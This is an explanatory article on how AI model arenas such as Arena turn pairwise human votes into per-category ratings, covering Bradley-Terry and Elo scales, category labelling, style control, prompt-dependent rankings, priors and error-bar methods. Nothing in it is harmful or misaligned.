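# Rating AI models by task category from pairwise votes: Glicko-style uncertainty and correlated skills

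## How votes between two answers become ratings

An AI model arena is a website where people put a prompt to two unnamed AI models, read both answers and vote for the one they prefer. The operator uses the votes to rate each model and ranks the models on a public leaderboard. Voters don't need an answer key, so the method works for tasks that an ordinary exam cannot mark, such as drafting a wedding speech, as long as people can easily say which of two attempts they prefer. The best-known such site is Arena. The research group LMSYS started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it later became a company, first named LMArena.

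An overall leaderboard combines votes on every kind of prompt. Someone choosing a model for mathematics would rather have a ranking based on mathematics votes, and Arena publishes rankings for single categories. But each of these uses only a fraction of the votes, often too few to put the models in order. Votes from other categories might help, and understanding how requires knowing how a vote becomes a rating.

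### One vote, from prompt to leaderboard

When a user asks for help with an integral in Battle Mode, the site sends the prompt to two anonymous models and shows both answers, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). The user can ask the same pair follow-up questions before voting. After the vote, the site reveals the models' names and draws two new models for the next prompt. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote does not count towards the rankings if the voter already knows the names.

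The public dataset from LMArena (2025) records each vote as one row, which contains the conversation, the names of the two models, tags for the type of prompt, and one of four outcomes: model A won, model B won, a tie, or both bad. A language model assigns the tags, not the user. One conversation can yield several votes, because each new pair of models receives the previous winner's answer as context. About 70% of votes were the first in their session.

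Arena then cleans the votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a filter that thins out heavily repeated prompts, which removed around 10% of votes when Arena strengthened it in July 2025, and another for users who try to make a model reveal its identity, which removed under 4%. A later filter drops people with statistically odd voting patterns. Arena also gives less weight to very common matchups so that popular models do not dominate the fit. Since May 2026 it has also counted votes from ordinary one-model chats, 10% of which it turns into battles between two randomly drawn models. Finally, Arena fits a statistical model to all the remaining votes, using the open-source code that it introduced in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*.

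By 22 November 2026 the menu of Arena (2026) listed leaderboards in five groups:

| Group | Separate leaderboards |
|---|---|
| Chat | Text, Search, Vision, Document |
| Code | Building websites from a written request (WebDev) or from a picture (Image-to-WebDev) |
| Image | Making a picture from a written prompt; editing one picture; editing with several pictures |
| Video | Making a clip from a written prompt; making one from a still picture; editing a clip |
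| Agent | Overall, Alignment, Work, Coding, Chat, Task Outcome, Steering, Tool Use |

Arena's agent leaderboards cover models that carry out tasks with tools. They use behavioural signals such as file downloads and retries as well as preference votes, so the methods for rating votes apply to them only partly. The text leaderboard matters most here because it is divided into categories, including coding, mathematics, creative writing, instruction following, an expert category and eight occupational fields.

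### The Bradley-Terry model and Elo points

Arena's fit uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each AI model gets one number, its rating, written θ. The chance that A's answer beats B's is a logistic function of the difference between their ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

Equal ratings give a probability of 50%. As A's lead grows, the probability rises more and more slowly and never reaches 100%. This is the same as assuming that the logarithm of the odds equals the rating difference.

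Leaderboards rarely print θ itself. They print Elo points, after Arpad Elo, the physicist and chess master who devised the rating system that the US Chess Federation adopted in 1960. With R for a rating in Elo points, the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, the convention that *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) also follows for Arena's votes. One unit of θ is 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, Elo points.

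| Lead in Elo points | Lead in θ | Odds | Chance of winning a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

Arena says it multiplies the fitted coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000, a "purely cosmetic" change that brings the numbers into the range of chess ratings. The factor of 400 is correct for base-10 coefficients. Ordinary logistic regression software uses base e, so multiplying its coefficients by 400 makes every rating gap 2.3 times too large.

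Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026) estimated in *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* that Gemini 2.5 Pro led Claude Opus 4 on mathematics prompts by 0.630 in base e, which equals 109 Elo points, or about a 65% chance of winning a vote. Gaps at the top of a leaderboard are usually much smaller. On 22 November 2026, Arena's creative-writing page ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first with 1,525 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,521. Taken at face value, that 4-point lead gives Claude Fable 5.2 a 50.6% chance of winning a vote between the two. The fifteenth model, at 1,482, would still win about 44 votes in 100 against the leader.

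The Bradley-Terry model also links the results of different matchups. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A must lead C by 200 and win 76% of the votes between them, even if nobody has ever compared A with C. This lets a few votes per pair support a full ranking. It also assumes that preferences are consistent across matchups. People could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of ratings can reproduce that.

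### Why each category has its own zero

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating leaves each predicted probability unchanged. Votes therefore can't determine the overall level of the ratings, and someone has to choose it. In an analysis of how scores had shifted over time, LMArena fixed an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and rated the others relative to it. Li and colleagues instead made the scores in each category sum to zero, so a score shows how far a model is above or below the category average.

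Every vote compares two answers to the same prompt, so no vote compares a mathematics answer with a coding answer. The ratings in each category can therefore be shifted separately. For example, one could add 500 points to every mathematics rating and subtract 200 from every coding rating, and the ratings would fit the votes equally well.

Suppose A has 1,300 points in mathematics and 1,340 in coding, while B has 1,250 and 1,210. A's scores don't show whether it is better at coding than at mathematics, because they depend on the model used to pin each scale. If the operator had pinned both scales to an old model that was especially bad at mathematics, every other model's mathematics score would be higher, even though none of them had improved. The gaps between models can be compared across categories. A leads B by 50 points in mathematics and by 130 in coding, which means winning 57% of votes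 in mathematics and 68% in coding. Any information passed from one category to another has to be about these gaps.

The same caution applies to comparing scores over time. Arena reports that the average score of the five leading text models rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500 less than three years later. This rise is meaningful only as a growing gap from older models on a scale whose zero point has stayed fixed.

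### The basic Elo update

Arena computes its ratings from all the votes at once. Chess federations traditionally worked game by game, with a rule simple enough for a pocket calculator:

$$R_A^{\text{new}} = R_A + K\,(S - E)$$

Here S is the result for A (1 for a win, 0 for a loss, ½ for a draw), E is A's probability of winning under the Elo formula before the vote, and K sets the size of the step. Suppose A is rated 1,200, B is rated 1,100, and K is 32, a common value in chess. E is then 0.64. If B wins the vote, A drops by 32 × 0.64 = 20.5 points to 1,179.5, and B rises by the same amount to 1,120.5. If A wins, A gains only 11.5 points and B loses the same amount, because that result was more likely.

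The rule is closely related to the Bradley-Terry fit. The quantity S − E is the slope of the log-likelihood of one vote with respect to A's rating θ, so each update is a small step towards ratings that make that vote more probable. But the ratings never settle. If A and B start level, again with K at 32, and A wins one vote and then B wins one, B finishes 2.9 points ahead only because its win came later, whereas a fit to both votes together gives them equal ratings. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) describes this sensitivity to recent votes as both the benefit and the drawback of updating online, that is, vote by vote. Online ratings track changes over time, while a fit to the whole batch of votes converges on the true ratings if fixed true ratings exist.

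Another weakness of the basic rule is that K is the same for a model with ten votes as for one with ten thousand, even though the first model's rating is mostly guesswork. This matters more for small categories. Glicko, a later system, fixes this by storing an uncertainty, called the rating deviation, with each rating.

### How thin the votes become

LMArena's arena-human-preference-140k dataset, released in July 2025, contains about 140,000 votes collected in the text arena between 17 April and 25 July of that year. Li and two colleagues kept the 30 models that appeared most often and put each vote into exactly one of ten categories, which left 81,150 votes. They used this selection again in *Low Rank for Rank* (2026). The vote counts in the table are theirs, and the averages are calculated from them. The average per model counts each vote once for each of its two models, and the average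 per pair divides the votes by the 435 possible pairs of the 30 models.

| Category | Votes | Average per model | Average per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical coding | 19,091 | 1,273 | 44 |
| General | 14,682 | 979 | 34 |
| Creative, practical | 12,395 | 826 | 28 |
| Mathematics | 6,583 | 439 | 15 |
| Creative writing | 6,432 | 429 | 15 |
| Instruction following | 5,885 | 392 | 14 |
| Analytical | 5,686 | 379 | 13 |
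| Creative, abstract | 4,744 | 316 | 11 |
| Domain knowledge | 2,953 | 197 | 7 |
| General coding | 2,699 | 180 | 6 |

In general coding, the 30 best-covered models average about 180 votes each, spread over 29 opponents. Even if a model's opponents were all equally strong, 180 votes would determine its win rate only to within about 7 percentage points at 95% confidence, or roughly 50 Elo points. For comparison, when LMArena fitted a basic Bradley-Terry model to the whole dataset, the ten highest-rated models all lay within 63 points of one another. A newly released model, which is often the one people most want to know about, starts with far fewer votes.

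### Three ways to use the votes

One response is to ignore categories and fit a single overall rating per model. With 30 models, this means estimating 29 rating gaps from 81,150 votes, which gives stable estimates. But a single rating hides any real differences between categories, so a poet and a programmer see the same ratings.

The opposite choice is to fit each category separately. There are then 290 gaps to estimate from the same votes, and a mathematics rating can reflect only mathematics. Some of the resulting differences between categories will be real and others will be noise, and it can be hard to tell them apart. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which also draws on the 140k data, places a Mistral model second for prompts that call for creativity and tenth for creative writing. The 95% intervals for those ranks, 1 to 7 and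 6 to 10, overlap, so the difference may be noise. An Amazon Nova model comes ninth or tenth in all five categories with available ranks, so an overall rating would lose very little information about it.

Partial pooling is a compromise between rating each category separately and lumping categories together. It estimates each category from its own votes and also from votes in other categories, with the data determining how much those other votes count. Suppose two models, X and Y, have the average number of votes for a pair. X has won 28 of 44 votes on technical coding, a lead of about 97 Elo points, and they have split six votes on general coding three to three. Separate ratings based on this pair alone would make them equal at general coding, based on only six votes. Combining the two categories would put X ahead by 85 points in both. Partial pooling gives X a lead between 0 and 85 points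 in general coding, and the difficulty is choosing that figure well.

For two kinds of coding, most people would lean towards the larger number. Coding and mathematics are a harder case, because although both reward careful step-by-step reasoning, a developer could train a model heavily on software without changing its algebra much. A coding vote can count as some fraction of a mathematics vote only if models that lead in coding tend to lead in mathematics too. That fraction depends on how strong the tendency is, which has to be estimated from the same scarce votes.

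## Deciding what counts as a category and whose votes count

How much we can learn about a model's skill at mathematics from a coding vote depends on which prompts the operator has filed under "coding" and "mathematics". Before fitting any ratings, someone has to define these categories and decide whose votes to count. Either decision can change the models' ranking.

### How prompts get their labels

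Some labels come from the record of the conversation. Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights*, a post from October 2024, lists categories for conversations with several turns and for queries longer than 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). These long queries were about 10% of all prompts. Users can also choose the category, for instance by going to the separate arena for building websites. But most categories that people care about require a judgement about what the user is asking for.

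Arena began each of these categories with a written checklist. Its mathematics category required actual calculation or deduction, so it included requests to find the derivative of a polynomial but not requests to explain what a derivative is. Its creative writing category included a sarcastic thank-you email but not an ordinary one. A simple program identified coding prompts by looking for code blocks, commands and the names of programming languages. For creative writing, a language model applied the checklist to each prompt, because 2 million prompts were too many to label by hand.

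Arena tested such labellers on random samples of 2,000 to 5,000 battles, using a model that reasoned step by step to supply the reference labels. The cheaper model it chose for creative writing agreed with the reference on 96.1% of prompts and found 96.6% of the creative ones (its recall), but only 66.7% of the prompts it labelled creative were creative according to the reference (its precision). These figures imply that only about 7.5% of the sample was creative writing, so mislabelling a small share of the other prompts was enough to fill a third of the category with the wrong ones.

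### What a wrong label does to a rating

Missing some creative prompts does little harm if the misses are random, because the category only loses a few votes. Wrongly including other prompts is worse because it can bias the ratings. Suppose model A leads model B by 100 Elo points on creative prompts and the two are level on everything else. A wins 64% of the creative votes and 50% of the others. If a third of the category's votes come from non-creative prompts, A wins 59% overall, and its published lead is 66 points. If B leads by 100 points on the non-creative prompts, A's published lead falls to 33. Collecting more votes narrows the error bars but doesn't correct the bias.

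The real damage is probably smaller than this, because many of the wrongly included prompts will be borderline cases on which the models perform much as they do on creative ones. Arena's coding rule has a different problem, because it searched both the prompt and the answers for code. If a model answers a vague request with a program, the vote can enter the coding category, but it might not if the same request is answered in prose. Labelling from the prompt alone prevents the models' answers from affecting which votes count.

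### Why category leaderboards look alike

A message on Arena can have several tags, one or none, and Arena computes each category's leaderboard by running its usual method on the votes with that tag. In the 140k dataset, a request for brand names combining Lego with resume building is tagged for domain knowledge, specificity and technical accuracy, so a vote on it counts toward three category leaderboards.

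When two categories share votes, their rankings look more alike. Suppose each category has 1,000 votes, 500 of which are shared. Model A leads model B by 100 points on prompts found only in the first category, trails by 100 on prompts found only in the second, and ties on the shared prompts. The published ratings will show A ahead by about 49 points in the first category and B ahead by about 49 in the second, so the 200-point difference between the unshared prompts appears as 98 points. Because half of each category's votes are shared, the random errors in the ratings are also correlated. If A happens to do well on the shared prompts, its rating rises in both categories.

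Arena compared its category leaderboards using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. All the correlations were fairly high, but coding, mathematics and hard prompts resembled one another more than they resembled creative writing. Arena called the differences between categories "on the smaller side, although not insignificant". Correlations between published leaderboards are a poor guide to correlations between skills, because both overlap and sampling noise affect them. Some of the similarity must come from overlap, since the checklist for hard prompts includes problem-solving and technical accuracy, which many coding and mathematics prompts also require. Sampling noise in the votes that two categories don't share makes their rankings look less alike.

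Voters' tastes can also make rankings similar across categories. If people like long, neatly formatted answers to every kind of prompt, the same models gain in every category. Suppose skills in two categories have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a standard deviation of 50 points across models. Suppose also that each model gets a style bonus, unrelated to its skill, that is the same in both categories. If the bonus has a standard deviation of 25 points across models, the correlation between the ratings rises to 0.6.

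### Taking style out of the ratings

Style control estimates this bonus and removes it. It adds terms to the Bradley-Terry model for measurable differences between the two answers:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \dots$$

Here z₁ might be the difference in length between A's answer and B's, and z₂ the difference in the number of headings. The regression estimates the ratings together with the γ's, which measure how strongly voters respond to each feature. Suppose A typically writes twice as much as B and wins 60% of the votes between them, a lead of 70 points. If the difference in length accounts for 40 of those points, A's adjusted lead is 30 points, or a 54% chance of winning when the answers are equally long.

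The fit can separate length from skill only because a model's answers vary in length. It can compare votes in which A wrote much more than B with votes in which A wrote about as much. If every model always wrote answers of its own fixed length, any value of γ₁ would fit equally well, because the ratings would shift to compensate.

LMSYS introduced style control in *Does style matter?* (2024) to explain why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Controlling for length and markdown (the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold text) changed the ranking, and LMSYS described the effect of style as strong. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added controls for the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Scale AI also applies style control in its own arena, according to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

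These adjustments can remove too much. Arena warns that its sentiment analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go along with better answers. Length has the same problem, since a complete proof is longer than one with a missing step. Style control estimates which model people would prefer if the answers had the same length and formatting, which is useful for comparing skills across categories. But someone choosing a chatbot may reasonably prefer the unadjusted ranking, because they will read its answers at whatever length it writes them. Neither ranking measures whether answers are true. In July 2026, Arena launched a separate leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference.

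### From narrow categories to single prompts

A narrow category matches a user's needs more closely, but it can easily have too few votes for a stable ranking. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that SQL database queries made up only 0.6% of Arena's prompts. It estimates that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, which means collecting around a million votes across all categories. Ranking models on one particular kind of SQL query would require a far larger total.

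The alternative is to let ratings depend on features of the prompt and to fit all the votes together. Menendez, Liu and Dai, in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, did this with the ten tags in the 140k dataset. Each of ten models has a base rating plus an adjustment for every tag:

$$\theta_i(x) = \beta_{0i} + \beta_{i1}x_1 + \dots + \beta_{i10}x_{10}$$

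where x₁ is 1 if the prompt has the first tag and 0 otherwise. A prompt with three tags gets three adjustments, and each vote enters the fit once however many tags it has.

A model's rank can change greatly with the combination of tags. For prompts tagged only as code, Grok-4 ranks fifth of the ten models, with a 95% interval from third to eighth. For code prompts also tagged for complexity, domain knowledge, problem solving, real-world use and technical accuracy, it ranks last, with an interval containing only that rank. Qwen-Max ranks second on those prompts, with an interval from first to third, but ninth on a creative mix of tags, where Grok-4 ranks first. A single coding leaderboard would average over such differences. However, the fit assumes that the complexity tag changes a model's rating by the same amount for a poem as for a program. The ranking for code alone depends heavily on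 this assumption if few real prompts have only that tag.

Menendez and colleagues also fitted ratings that change linearly with prompt length, using about 55,000 older votes and five models. Between 14 and 88 tokens, GPT-4-1106 was clearly first, GPT-4-0613 second and Vicuna-7b last. Beyond 1,127 tokens, every model's rank interval ran from first to fifth. The fit multiplies the error in each estimated slope by prompt length, so the uncertainty eventually exceeds the differences between models. The wide intervals therefore don't show that the models were equally good at long prompts.

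Prompt-to-Leaderboard drops tags and produces a set of ratings for each prompt. Frick and colleagues replaced the part of a small language model that chooses the next word with a layer that outputs a rating for each of 130 AI models. They then trained the modified model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. The modified model reads only the prompt, so it can produce a leaderboard before any of the rated models has answered.

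They tested the network on 41,507 votes it had not seen. An ordinary overall leaderboard predicted these votes better than coin flips, and the network improved on the leaderboard by several times as much as the leaderboard improved on coin flips. They also built routers, which send each prompt to whichever of 34 models the network rates highest for it. In January 2025 the best router scored 1,389 on Arena, against 1,364 for the strongest single model. That 25-point lead amounts to winning 53.6% of votes. When they compared each system's score in its worst category, the gap was 51 points.

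To rank models in a category, one can also predict every matchup on a sample of prompts and fit one Bradley-Terry model to the predictions. For mathematics and for Chinese, 100 to 250 prompts were enough for this ranking to match the one from held-out votes almost as well as a direct fit to the category's training votes did. A company could do the same with its own past prompts without collecting votes on them. But both test categories were large, so the result is weaker evidence for rare tasks, where the network has to extrapolate. The network's ratings also lack error bars, so a user can't tell which differences are guesses.

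One variant of the network uses "both bad" votes. Frick and colleagues imagined a bad model with a rating of 0 and set the chance of such a vote at 1/(1 + e^θ_A + e^θ_B). That chance is a third when both models have a rating of 0 and about 6% when both have a rating of 2. This gives every prompt the same zero point, which ordinary votes can't provide. In principle, one could then say that a model is better at coding than at mathematics, if voters are equally quick to call an answer bad in both.

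### When voters disagree

Even a ranking for a single prompt combines votes from people who want different things. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of people rank them from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. A Bradley-Terry fit puts a, b and c on top, the three models the minority likes least. In a second population, everyone's favourite is a, b or c, yet every matchup has the same result as in the first, so the two populations are indistinguishable unless the votes record who cast them.

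The paper uses a test called local stability. A top-k list fails if more than 1/k of users prefer the same excluded model to every model on the list. In the first population, the top-three list fails because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer model f to all three.

To try this on realistic preferences, Haghtalab and colleagues simulated users from the 140k votes. They took 20 leading models and the 20 largest category tags, and scattered users' preferences around each category's Bradley-Terry ranking. The overall Bradley-Terry ranking failed the test for its top four and top five when the scatter was small, failed for the top five when it was moderate, and passed in every case when it was wide. Their own methods, which search for models that suit users poorly served by the list so far, passed in every case at all three levels of scatter.

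The simulation assumes that differences between category rankings reflect real differences in taste. Seven models came first in at least one category, but 16 of the 20 categories each had 4% of the votes or less, so some of those models may have come first because of noise. The new methods also need many votes from each person. In one run, the median simulated user made 24 comparisons, chosen based on earlier answers. An arena that gets only a vote or two from most visitors could not use these methods without changes.

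Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, measured disagreement directly. Their study, HUMAINE, recruited 23,404 paid participants in the United States and Britain, divided into 22 groups by age, ethnicity and politics. Each person chose a topic and sent at least three messages to two unnamed models at once. The statistical model gave each of 28 AI models a general rating plus adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics, and kept each adjustment small unless the votes supported a larger one.

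Age mattered most. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, against 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Chance would also move ranks within political and ethnic groups, so the larger figure for age probably reflects a real difference. But people chose their own topics, so if older people asked about different things, part of the age effect is a category effect rather than a difference in taste.

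Tie rates and rankings also depend on the question voters answer. In Petrova and colleagues' study, 10% of participants called a tie when choosing an overall winner, compared with 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. Grok-3 came second for reasoning and eighth for communication style. An operator could therefore divide a leaderboard by the quality people judge as well as by prompt type, but a category with many ties would need more votes to separate the models.

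HUMAINE weights its age, ethnic and political adjustments by each group's share of the census population. Suppose a model gains 30 points among people under 35, loses 30 among those 55 and over, and is unaffected in between. On a site where 60% of voters are young and 10% are old, its rating rises by 15 points. In a population that is 30% young and 40% old, it falls by 3. Arena's public vote records don't include voters' ages, so nobody can use them to correct for age. HUMAINE can't replace a coding leaderboard, since 71.5% of its conversations were requests for information and only 2.4% were technical assistance.

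### Choosing the categories

The main argument for broad categories is that more votes make their ratings more precise. In the earlier table of vote counts, domain knowledge and general coding each have fewer than 3,000 votes, below the 3,000 to 5,000 that Frick and colleagues thought a stable SQL ranking would need. A narrow category is worth having when it would change someone's choice of model, as separating the two kinds of coding prompt would for someone considering Grok-4. Partial pooling reduces the loss of precision in narrow categories by using votes from neighbouring ones, so an operator who plans to use it can divide categories more finely.

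Overlapping labels work well for a reader who will look at only one leaderboard. A prompt that asks for a program to solve an equation is both coding and mathematics, and counting it in both gives each ranking more votes. Exclusive labels are safer when votes in one category will inform ratings in another, because a method that treats the categories as separate would count a shared vote twice. However, they force an arbitrary choice for mixed prompts. Fitting all the tags in one regression avoids both the double counting and the arbitrary choice if the tags' effects are additive.

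Weighting by traffic means counting every vote equally, so the ranking reflects whatever visitors happened to ask, and that mix changes over time. Arena found that the shares of coding, mathematics and hard prompts had grown since 2023, and that hard prompts became more common during the school year. An operator with a particular use in mind can give more weight to votes on the prompts that matter for it, but this makes the ranking less precise. Suppose 80% of a category's 1,000 votes are on easy prompts and 20% on hard ones, but the intended use is half and half. Each easy vote then gets a weight of 0.625 and each hard vote 2.5. The usual formula for effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, gives 640, so the reweighted ranking is about as precise as one from 640 equally weighted votes. The same formula can be used to calculate how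 much precision is lost by reweighting voters by age.

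## Fitting ratings within one category, with error bars

Once an operator has decided which votes belong to a category, rating its models is a fairly standard statistical problem. Since December 2023, Arena has fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all its votes at once instead of updating Elo ratings after each vote. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced the switch, which gave steadier ratings and precise confidence intervals. The same method works for a category with 3,000 votes, although small categories have some problems that rarely matter with a million.

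### The likelihood and its peak

Write w_ij for the number of votes that model i has won against model j. Leaving ties aside for now, the log-likelihood of the votes in one category is

$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}\,\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

This is the logarithm of the probability that the ratings θ give to the votes people actually cast. Maximum likelihood means choosing the ratings that make it as large as possible. Its slope with respect to one model's rating is

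$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_i} = \sum_j \left(w_{ij} - n_{ij}\,p_{ij}\right)$$

where n_ij is the number of votes between i and j, and p_ij is the predicted chance that i wins one of them. The slope is therefore the model's actual wins minus its predicted wins, and at the peak these are equal for every model. In the earlier coding example, X had won 28 of 44 votes against Y. With only those two models, the peak is at a gap of ln(28/16) = 0.56, or 97 Elo points.

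The formula uses only the counts w_ij, so software can merge identical votes into one row with a count. In *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations*, Clayton describes cutting the running time from 19 minutes to 8 seconds with this and other changes.

### What a prior repairs

A model that has won every vote has no finite maximum-likelihood rating, because raising its rating always makes the votes slightly more probable. If the models fall into two groups and nobody has compared a model in one group with a model in the other, the votes can't determine the rating gap between the groups.

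Large datasets seldom have these problems, even with many pairs missing. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.37 million Arena votes that compared only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs of models. But in a narrow category, a model released last week could easily have only five votes and have won them all.

The usual repair is a prior. If each rating comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, the logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

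$$\ell(\theta) - \sum_i \frac{\theta_i^2}{2\tau^2}$$

The new term penalises extreme ratings and guarantees a single finite peak. Arena describes adding a similar penalty to its extended Bradley-Terry model, partly because the model may not have a unique solution when the sample is small.

The choice of τ hardly matters with plenty of votes, but it matters a great deal for an undefeated model. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* uses τ = 1, which is 174 Elo points, and this shrinks X's lead over Y only from 97 points to 93. If A has won all five of its votes against B, the same prior puts A's lead at 284 points. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used a far weaker penalty, equivalent to τ = 10, with one reference rating fixed at zero. If B is the reference, A's lead becomes 810 points. Five votes are too few to show which estimate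 is closer to the true lead, so the operator has to choose τ on other grounds, such as how widely ratings spread in categories with more votes.

The prior also makes ratings comparable between groups of models that no votes connect, but only by assuming that the groups have similar averages. With τ = 1 and 15 models in each group, it implies a 95% chance that the two averages lie within 124 points of each other. That would be a poor assumption if one group were two years newer, given how fast Arena's top scores have risen. Collecting a few votes on pairs with one model from each group is much safer.

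### From curvature to error bars

The peak gives the ratings, and the sharpness of the peak shows how well the votes determine them. Call the peak θ̂. The slope there is zero, so the first term in a Taylor expansion of the log-posterior that depends on θ is the quadratic one:

$$\log p(\theta \mid \text{votes}) \approx \text{constant} - \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top A\,(\theta-\hat\theta)$$

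This is the logarithm of a normal density with mean θ̂ and covariance matrix A⁻¹. Using that normal distribution in place of the true posterior is the Laplace approximation. The entries of the curvature matrix A come from differentiating the slope once more and changing the sign:

$$A_{ii} = \sum_j n_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij}) + \frac{1}{\tau^2}, \qquad A_{ij} = -\,n_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$$

Without the prior, every row of A adds up to zero, because adding the same amount to every rating leaves the likelihood unchanged. A then has no inverse, so a fit without a prior needs another constraint, such as fixing one model's rating.

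If Σ = A⁻¹, the variance of the rating gap between models i and j is Σ_ii + Σ_jj − 2Σ_ij. For two models and a very weak prior, this reduces to 1/(n p(1−p)). X's 28 wins in 44 votes then give it a lead of 97 points with a 95% margin of 107, so we can't tell which model is better even in the category with more votes. The 3–3 result in general coding gives a gap of 0 with a 95% margin of 278.

The Laplace approximation is good when there are many votes and they are fairly balanced. It is worse for A's five straight wins, where the exact posterior is lopsided. With τ = 1, the approximation gives a 3.8% chance that B is the better model, while numerical integration of the exact posterior gives 2.1%.

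### How many votes a margin takes

The factor p(1−p) in the curvature is the Fisher information of one vote, meaning how much a vote is expected to tell about the rating difference. It is largest when the models are evenly matched, at ½ × ½ = ¼. After n votes the information is n/4 and the standard error of the gap is 2/√n. Multiplying by 173.7 converts this to Elo points:

$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{95\% margin} \approx \frac{681}{\sqrt{n}}$$

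For two evenly matched models, the 95% margin of error on the rating gap is ±68 points after 100 votes, ±21.5 after 1,000 and ±6.8 after 10,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many votes. Mismatched models need more votes to reach the same margin, because their results are more predictable and each vote provides less information. That information, p(1 − p) where p is the stronger model's chance of winning, falls from 0.25 for evenly matched models to 0.18 at a 200-point gap and 0.08 at 400 points.

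Small gaps at the top of a leaderboard therefore take very many votes to confirm. In creative writing, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Gemini 4 Argon by 4 points, and it would take about 29,000 direct votes between them to reduce the margin of error to 4 points. Even then, if the true gap were exactly 4 points, the measured gap would exceed the margin of error only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 59,000 votes.

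Votes against other opponents also reduce the margin for a pair of models. In the 140k dataset's general coding category, the average pair had only six votes, which by themselves leave a margin of 278 points. If all 30 models were evenly matched and every pair had six votes, the full fit would reduce the margin for any pair to 72 points, because each pair has 28 opponents in common. Most of this precision comes from votes against these shared opponents, so it depends on preferences being as consistent as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

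### Bootstrap and sandwich intervals

The Laplace margin relies on the Bradley-Terry model to predict how noisy votes are. Two other methods measure the noise from the votes themselves. One is the bootstrap, which draws a new dataset of the same size from the recorded votes, with replacement, and refits the ratings. This is repeated a few hundred times (Raychev and colleagues used 200 refits), and the spread of the refitted ratings gives the interval.

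The sandwich method reaches much the same answer with a formula. Let x_t be a vector with 1 for the first model in vote t, −1 for the second and 0 elsewhere. Let y_t be the result and p_t the predicted chance of a win. Then, without a prior and with one rating fixed,

$$\text{covariance} = A^{-1} B A^{-1}, \qquad B = \sum_t (y_t - p_t)^2\, x_t x_t^\top$$

The formula is called a sandwich because B lies between two copies of A⁻¹. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, the average squared error (y − p)² is p(1−p), so B is about equal to A and the formula reduces to about A⁻¹. The formula still gives valid large-sample intervals for the best-fitting ratings when the model is wrong.

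*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods in simulations and preferred the sandwich method because its intervals were smaller in large samples. The intervals contained the true ratings about as often as they should, however many models were rated. But the simulated votes followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly and there were only 20 trials per setting, so the simulations mainly check that the formula works when its assumptions hold.

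The bootstrap and the sandwich formula can both fail badly with few votes. Resampling A's five wins over B always produces five wins, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. With τ = 1, the sandwich formula gives a margin of 105 points around A's 284-point lead, because the fitted ratings made all five wins likely. The Laplace margin is 313 points, which is far more sensible for five votes. Laplace with a reasonable prior is the better default for a category with few votes per model, while the sandwich is better for large categories, where errors in the Bradley-Terry model matter more than the prior.

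### What Arena-Rank computes

Arena's leaderboard used the bootstrap until July 2025, then switched to a closed-form interval based on the same large-sample theory as the sandwich. Arena reported that the two methods agreed closely on its data. The switch, together with other changes, made LMArena's Arena-Rank package more than 30 times faster than the old code.

Since May 2026, the Bradley-Terry fit has included two terms, in addition to the style terms, that correct biases in the votes Arena collects from ordinary one-model chats. One adjusts for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left. The other adjusts for the advantage a model has when the same organisation made the model that wrote the earlier answers.

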